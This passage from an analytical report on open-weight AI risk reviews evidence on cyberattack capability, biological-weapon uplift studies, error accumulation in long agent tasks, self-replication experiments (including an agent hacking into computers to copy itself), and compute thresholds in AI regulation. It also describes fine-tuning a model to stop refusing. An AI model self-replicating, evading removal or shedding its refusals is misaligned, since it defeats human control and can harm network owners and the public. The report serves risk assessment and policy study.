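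The gap came from the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model met 21. If the averages give both scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier one, at about 78% to 75%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. An attacker who could retry after failing could therefore make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

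Neither Mediafax nor The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the scaffold, so these results don't show how much it contributed. The pattern resembles AISI's finding that open models fall further behind as an attack gets longer. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, says low prices also give companies a reason to test their own defences with open models.

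There is less evidence from real networks. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The contest avoids the main weakness of simulations, because nobody had planted a route for the agent to find. But Tenzai is a specialist company that built a system around the models, so its win shows what experts can do with open models but is much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

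### Has wide access changed the amount of harm?

A few weeks before the end of October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the cyber risk had been exaggerated, and he repeats the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Warnings about Mythos Preview had implied that criminals with such a model would cause a disaster. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open model to cross the same threshold, but more than a month after anyone could download it, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

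Lambert went further and claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, attacks would have increased, but the leak would have accelerated an existing trend without causing a step change in risk. He treats the warnings as a testable prediction and expected it to prove wrong.

This argument concerns the last of the four links in the first section. Lambert accepts that open models can produce exploits but doubts that exploits lead directly to widespread harm. In his example, Epoch's Firefox attack, whoever has the exploit must still set up a website and get people with the vulnerable version to visit it before they update. In April, though, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had already conceded that attacks on computer systems were a more tangible danger than the risks raised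 about earlier open models.

A wave of critical flaws was then disclosed in widely used software, including GitLab, in what some people called "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft, and the specialists who respond to attacks were reportedly overstretched. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He said that he is not a security expert and that "fine" may be the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry now has to make. He also gave more credit than before to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

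The October disclosures are hard to interpret. Defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed and can then repair them, so a surge in disclosures may mean that defenders are using AI well. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview in April. These companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, which had no access. The increase was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may already have differed from the others. Lambert himself thinks the cryptocurrency industry is a poor indicator of new harm because thefts there were common long before these models existed.

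The security researcher Joshua Saxe takes nearly the opposite view in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He considered GLM-5.2, a weaker model than GLM-5.3, more dangerous than Mythos Preview because attackers could obtain and modify it. He argues that criminals and state hackers already use AI systems to write some of their tools, and that open models will let them find unknown flaws in private and build reliable exploits for those flaws. He also expects attackers to fine-tune open models to run long scams on many victims at once, with little human supervision. Faster software repairs would not prevent these scams, because they don't require an exploit.

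Saxe and Lambert disagree more about the size of the threat than about policy, since Saxe also thinks the debate has focused too much on keeping frontier models away from attackers. They disagree more sharply about what the lack of visible harm in the month since GLM-5.3's release proves. Lambert relies on it as evidence, but an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret leaves no public evidence until someone detects the intrusion, which may take months.

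## Biological and chemical weapons assistance

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whereas an agent can attack a private copy of a program as often as its user likes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, so real events provide no evidence either. Researchers instead ask models questions about laboratory problems, watch people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, or train a model to be as dangerous as possible and then test it. Almost all of this work concerns biology, so there is much less evidence about chemical weapons.

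### What a model can and cannot contribute

A model can find and combine published information, plan a project, suggest why an experiment failed and operate specialist software. Olvera accepts in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that models speed up the research and planning. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, told Transformer that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

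Biologists use design software that is trained on biological data and often takes programming skill to run. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents could operate this software for novices and let experts test far more designs.

A model can't supply materials, equipment, time or manual skill. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, where people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to measure liquid accurately with a pipette, one of the most basic tools in a laboratory.

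### Questions about failed experiments

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is marked right only if it picks out all the correct ones. A similar question about home brewing might describe a batch of beer that stopped fermenting after two days and ask which of eight explanations fit. A brewing manual might cover all eight, but the brewer would still have to work out which ones apply to this batch.

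The table's scores for people come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), its scores for open models from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and its last row from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The score for OpenAI's o3 dates from the test's launch in 2025.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
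| Novices with internet search | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with internet search | 22.2% |
| Novices with internet search and 2025 models | 27.7% |
| o3 (closed, 2025) | 43.8% |
| Kimi K3 (open, 2026) | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open, 2026) | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 (open, 2026) | 56.4% |
| Newest closed models in May 2026 | 55–61% |

Novices and virologists could search the same web pages, but the virologists scored four times as high. Search can supply facts without supplying the judgement needed to tell which ones matter.

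The three open models scored 7 to 13 points higher than o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). GLM-5.2 scored about as high as some of the best closed models of the previous month. Differences of a few points mean little, because different organisations ran the tests and may have used different settings. SecureBio has since reported that an unreleased closed model scored higher than any other model it has tested.

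*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that high scores on such written questions may not predict success in a complete experiment. It adds that models may have seen similar questions in training and that developers can tune models for a test.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. Refusals offer little protection when an open model runs on a user's own hardware, because the user can remove them.

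### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much models help people with no background in biology. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several frontier models from 2025, while others had only internet search.

After statistical adjustment, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

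The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison is uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and just ten novices answered all the written questions.

Models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Most novices tried to check the answers, but about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. In effect, novices were unreliable at checking answers and sometimes made good ones worse.

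Models did not help on one set of tasks, for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with only internet search scored 58%, while those with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where models would have been useful. The result is uncertain because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

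### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation in a physical laboratory and found a much smaller benefit. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet and watch videos, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers.

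Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

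So few people succeeded that chance could have hidden a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

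The group with models did somewhat better on individual tasks. It had a higher success rate on four of the five, including one core task that 68.8% of its members completed, compared with 55.3% of the other group. It also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

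Small gains could matter if they applied to every step of a project. Olvera points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each would all succeed less than 1% of the time, so help with only some of them leaves the overall odds very low. But if a model multiplied the chance at every step by 1.42, to 71%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 9%. A factor of 0.74 would lower it to 0.1%. This is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and people can repeat some of them. In the trial, models did not help people complete all three core tasks.

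The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But they were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution that their results are not a worst-case estimate and don't show what models could do with extra scaffolding and tools, so the trial provides little evidence about the enhancements in the earlier sections.

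### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Lack of tacit skill is one explanation for the low success rates. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. But more than half of the novices managed one core task with only the internet, although experts had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

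Bad advice was another cause. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks to examine how much this mattered. It looked at a step in one core task where participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 model users who reached this step as successful, because their requests included the right materials. But many had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt. Another four chose the right materials but the wrong procedure.

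That left 29 people who could have completed the task, and 12 did. Their success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count of 56. If correct advice had brought all 60 people to that stage and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. The real number would probably have been lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

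Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. They suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit. No trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published, so nobody knows how much these improvements would help people in the laboratory. Even with the right materials and procedure, more than half of the participants failed the task.

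### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used further reinforcement learning to train it on biology questions with access to a web browser.

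The modified model scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. Across four SecureBio tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Majority voting among several answers did not improve its scores on the two tests where the researchers tried it.

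According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry. For biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. All eight tests of biological and chemical risk were about biology, so they provide little support for the conclusion about chemistry.

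OpenAI was judging its own product, but the study was more demanding than the usual practice of testing only the released version. The verdict may still be correct for gpt-oss, but open models have since become more capable. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 all score higher on the virology test than o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison. The gpt-oss study therefore no longer indicates the most an open model could contribute. The higher scores don't prove that the newer models reach High, because a test score doesn't measure how much a novice would gain from using them.

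OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk, because another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a model that performed no better than comparable open ones. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but small increases can add up. For example, five releases that each score 3 points higher than the last would raise the level by 15 points.

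### Why the methods from maths and code transfer poorly

An experiment takes far longer than a software test. When it fails, the person running it may not know what to change, because poor technique, the wrong materials and a mistake in the plan can all produce the same result.

This limits most of the enhancements in the earlier sections. Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning both depend on a quick way to check answers, which may be why OpenAI's extra training helped more with written questions than with finding mistakes in procedures. Retrieval can find a published procedure but not show why it failed in a particular laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial compared success with the amount of model use for only one task. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at it, though the data could not rule out a benefit.

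Troubleshooting help could still be valuable because experiments are slow. Suppose an experiment has one fault with ten possible causes, and each takes three weeks to check. Checking them in random order would take 5.5 attempts on average, or about four months. If a model could narrow the causes to two, the average would fall to 1.5 attempts, or about a month. A model that is good at diagnosis could save much more time than one that only finds facts the person could have looked up anyway. But its diagnosis depends on what the person reports, and a novice may not notice the important detail.

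Automated laboratories could also give models faster experimental results, closer to the rapid feedback they get from running code. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Someone with only a downloaded model would still need access to such a laboratory, and its operator could check what they wanted to make.

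## Long autonomous tasks and self-replication

In laboratory work, people carry out the steps and can catch some of a model's mistakes. An agent that runs unsupervised for hours or days has to find its own mistakes, and an early mistake that it misses can ruin the rest of the task.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose an agent has to copy 100 product pages to a new website, and the job succeeds only if every page is right. If the agent gets each page right with probability p, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability p^100. An agent with p = 0.95 succeeds 0.6% of the time, and one with p = 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time.

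Now add a scaffold that compares each page with the original, notices 90% of the bad ones and has the agent redo them once. The probability that a page ends up right is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993

The whole job then succeeds about 48% of the time, or roughly 80 times as often as before, with the same model.

This calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. But an agent that misread the instructions will probably misread them again, and if second tries work only half the time, the job succeeds 6% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo its failures, but it can't take back an email to a customer. If 10 of the 100 steps can't be undone, so that the scaffold helps only with the other 90, success falls from 48% to 31%.

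Real steps are rarely independent either. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) treats the simple formula as an upper bound, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But correlation can also raise the success rate. If an agent gets every step right in half of its runs and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 95% per step, but it finishes a long task about half the time.

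### Execution over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to calculate how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), this gives about 14 steps at p = 0.95 and 69 at p = 0.99. A small improvement in accuracy therefore allows much longer tasks, but only when accuracy is already high.

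They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number. Every turn, the model was given one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest of the seven Qwen and Gemma models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones.

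The models' accuracy fell over successive turns, partly because their own mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well with a long record if it was correct, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate.

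Qwen models trained to reason at length did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the record also helped the models that don't reason, so a scaffold that clears the context window may prevent some errors from spreading. Prompting models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add even seven numbers when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Majority voting helped only slightly.

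The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found that the risk of failure grew during a run. In one test, it grew within as few as 16 steps.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons measure a task by how long it takes a person, since real tasks have no natural unit of one step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, as measured in human time. Its 50% horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon at any other success rate q is

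horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a little less than the 19 minutes this formula gives. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 51 seconds for the model.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task. The fitted rate fell over time for every model, so agents should do better on very long tasks than they would at a constant failure rate, and worse on very short ones. But two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short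 ones, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The failure rate may only appear to fall, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 75% of 10-minute tasks. A constant failure rate that matched this result would predict 31% success on 40-minute tasks, but the agent succeeds on 52%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Its failure rate seems to fall with time, although it never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises during a task.

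Zhao tested whether the failure rate changes over the course of a task by comparing repeated runs of short tasks with single runs of longer ones. If the rate is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk of failure as one run of a 60-minute task. If both short runs succeed more often than the single long one, the rate is probably rising. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The older of METR's two data sets gave evidence of a rising rate for five frontier models, but in the newer one the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The comparison also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which can't be tested with METR's data.

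The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has not closed as models have improved. For nine of the ten most capable models in the newer data, Zhao's fitted curves put the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a quarter of that estimate, the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours. However, METR (2026) notes that both horizons come from one simple curve, so better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

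Someone who can check results and rerun failed tasks can make good use of a model on tasks at its 50% horizon. An agent acting alone on a system where mistakes are permanent needs much higher reliability, so it can handle only much shorter tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An enhancement that multiplies a weaker model's horizon of a few minutes by ten may therefore multiply a half-hour horizon by far less.

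Benchmark horizons may also overstate what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

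### Open models that copy themselves

Self-replication is a long task that could have serious consequences even if the model is only modestly capable, because a copy might keep running after people shut down the original. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models could already replicate themselves. They put each model in an agent scaffold, told it to replicate itself and checked the result when the agent reported that it had finished. A trial counted as successful if the AI system had created a separate, working copy of itself without human help. The researchers reported that this sometimes took more than 30 steps. According to a published summary of the paper, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%.

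The formula for accumulating errors implies that the agent would need 99.6% accuracy per step to succeed 90% of the time over 30 steps if it could not correct any mistakes. Its true accuracy may have been lower, because an agent that reads an error message can often try again.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, later tested 32 AI systems over hundreds of trials. Eleven replicated themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models tended to do better. Pan and colleagues say they followed the same test procedure as OpenAI and Google, which had earlier judged the risk from their own models to be minimal.

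The main objection is that the successes depended largely on the scaffold and the permissive setting. An open model's weights are ordinary files, and the scaffold ran the commands that copied and started them. The researchers supplied the goal, and the agents did not have to pay for computers or hide from anyone. The scaffold can't fully explain the successes, since 21 of the 32 systems failed, but no system could have succeeded without one.

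*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the results of Pan and colleagues as only weak evidence that models can replicate on their own.

### AISI's component tests

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five advanced models on tasks in four areas of autonomous replication: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running. UK AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment, simulating outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The 2026 evidence review counts the results as weak evidence against autonomous replication, because the models fell short on some of the skills it would require.

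In AISI's tests, frontier models' success rate on component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Their success rate on the whole process may be much lower. If a model had an independent 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. A model could also average 60% while always failing one essential task.

### Breaking into another computer

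In May 2026, Palisade Research tested a harder version, in which the agent had to break into another computer before copying a model to it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that each agent received a single instruction and no further help. The target computers had security flaws for the agent to find. A successful agent left a working model on the target computer, with its own copy of the scaffold and the instruction.

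| Model that carried out the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 81% |

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on a single data-centre chip, yet it matched GPT-5.4 and did far better than two frontier models from 2025. Some of its advantage may have come from the set-up, because the researchers let open models hand the copying to a second agent. Only the open models reproduced themselves, because the closed models copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. The closed models' scores therefore measure the ability to spread another model.

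Euronews (2026) reported that the study was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, but the Fudan results came earlier. Unlike the Fudan work, the study had a model break into another computer to copy itself there, and the new copy could attack the next computer in the same way.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". Quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he said the outcome might look much less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

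### Copying and surviving

A model needs only one successful run to copy itself, but a population of copies survives only if it makes new ones at least as fast as people remove old ones. Suppose each attempt to copy itself to a new computer has a 33% chance of success. If defenders remove each copy after two attempts on average, it leaves an average of 0.66 new copies, and the population dies out. If each copy can make four attempts, it leaves an average of 1.32, and the population grows by about a third each generation. At an 81% success rate, two attempts would be enough for growth.

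Both numbers would probably be worse for the agents outside a test. Better-protected computers would lower the success rate, and monitoring would reduce the number of attempts. Each copy also needs a computer powerful enough to run it. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 GB without compression, so most computers an agent broke into could not run a copy. A transfer of that size might attract attention.

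A large population of agents could survive even if each one is unreliable, because a mistake that ends one copy leaves the others running. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all depend on one security flaw, fixing that flaw could stop them from spreading, though it would not remove copies already running.

Neither the Fudan experiments nor AISI's component tests show an agent sustaining itself for long under realistic conditions, where it would have to find money and hardware and avoid detection. Palisade's test also has the agent break into a computer, but no defenders respond.

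Criminals could provide much of what the agents lack by renting servers, choosing poorly protected targets and restarting agents after they fail. Outside experts told Live Science that they worry less about AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

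## What the gains do to risk thresholds

Compute thresholds are based on how much computation went into training a model, and capability thresholds on what it can do in tests. Enhancements make both less reliable because they can make a model more capable after its training compute has been counted or it has been tested.

### What the compute rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the strictest limits.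 MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Rule | Limit | What counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All training, including fine-tuning before release | Extra safety duties |
| EU guidelines, for anyone who modifies another developer's model | One third of the original training compute | Training used for the modification | The modifier takes on a developer's duties |
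| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training and the developer's later fine-tuning | Safety reports and other duties |
| MIRI's proposal, new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | The training run | Prohibition |
| MIRI's proposal, existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Further training | Prohibition |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the weights. Another company fine-tunes it with 1% of that compute, or 8 × 10²² FLOP. The total is 8.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The second company would have had to use about 33 times as much compute to meet the one-third rule. If the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on some task, the model does that task as well as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the EU threshold. A scaffold, a search engine or a hundred attempts at each problem would add nothing to the total, because none of them changes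 the weights.

A 1% enhancement could push a model over the threshold only if it was already within about 1% of it. No regulator could reliably detect so small a difference, since the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%. The Commission deliberately set the one-third rule high. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning should not bring new duties, so that companies can build on existing models without a heavy burden.

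The EU guidelines count some computation that a narrower rule would miss. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. But it can leave out the computation used to train a stronger model that it distils from, or a separate model that scores answers. Both can make a small model much more capable.

California's law also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. But it covers only companies that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, so it doesn't cover a company that adds 1% more compute to someone else's model.

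Even the limits in MIRI's proposed treaty would allow most of the enhancements in this report. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3% of the limit on further training. Training s1 took at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.025% of the limit. The treaty's drafters count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and concede that nobody can stop people from using the ones with public weights. They intend the limit on further training to prevent large modifications.

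### Would counting inference help?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rule, a revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach and found that none imposes any duty tied to inference. A developer could therefore train a model below a threshold and make up the difference with inference, which *The Inference Gap* calls "threshold decoupling". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests including inference in any measure of a model's performance.

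Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't work. If someone runs a 100-billion-parameter model for 100 attempts of 10 million tokens each, the project uses about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 0.002% of the EU threshold, yet it could decide whether the project succeeds. A chatbot running the same model would exceed the threshold after about 50 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, even if all of them were harmless. A useful measure would have to estimate what a model can do with a given budget per task, which is close to testing its capabilities directly.

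### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla argues that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. In his data, described earlier, scores levelled off as token use grew, and models with more training scored higher at every budget. If that holds, a government can allow for enhancements by setting its limit lower:

training limit = level to prevent ÷ largest gain from enhancements

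To keep models from performing like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a government that expects gains of up to 100-fold would limit training compute to 10²⁴ FLOP. If the gain could reach 1,000-fold, as in Ord's example, the limit would have to be 10²³ FLOP.

A limit on training compute can account for these gains only if someone knows how large they can get. Ruiloba Portilla's data do not cover repeated sampling, and he says they are too thin to show whether the exchange rate between training and inference is changing. The largest gain measured on general benchmarks may also be smaller than the gain on one narrow, dangerous skill. The limit has to be lowered repeatedly, because better algorithms reach the same performance with less training each year. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well.

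I think the better defence of compute thresholds is a more modest one, that regulators can use them to decide which models to look at first. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Ansari accepts compute thresholds as a pre-screen of this kind, but not as a complete system.

The weakness of a pre-screen is that nobody has to examine the models it passes over. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had put off work on the designation criteria.

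The EU threshold covers more models every year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that dozens more might soon pass it, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. Raising the threshold would keep the rule focused on frontier models, but it would also release providers of older models from their duties just as cheap inference and better scaffolds are making those models more useful.

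### Capability thresholds and elicitation

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two main levels: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and Critical, for models that could open up new routes. Anthropic draws a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping more expert groups make new and potentially far more destructive ones.

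These thresholds don't depend on how a model got its abilities, so in principle they cover enhancements. But a test covers only the enhancements testers try. Developers can allow for untried enhancements in three ways.

Evaluators can test the model with good scaffolds, tools and large token budgets. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets, because a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a smaller test would have suggested that none of them could complete it. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget must be before increasing it no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It also hopes to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

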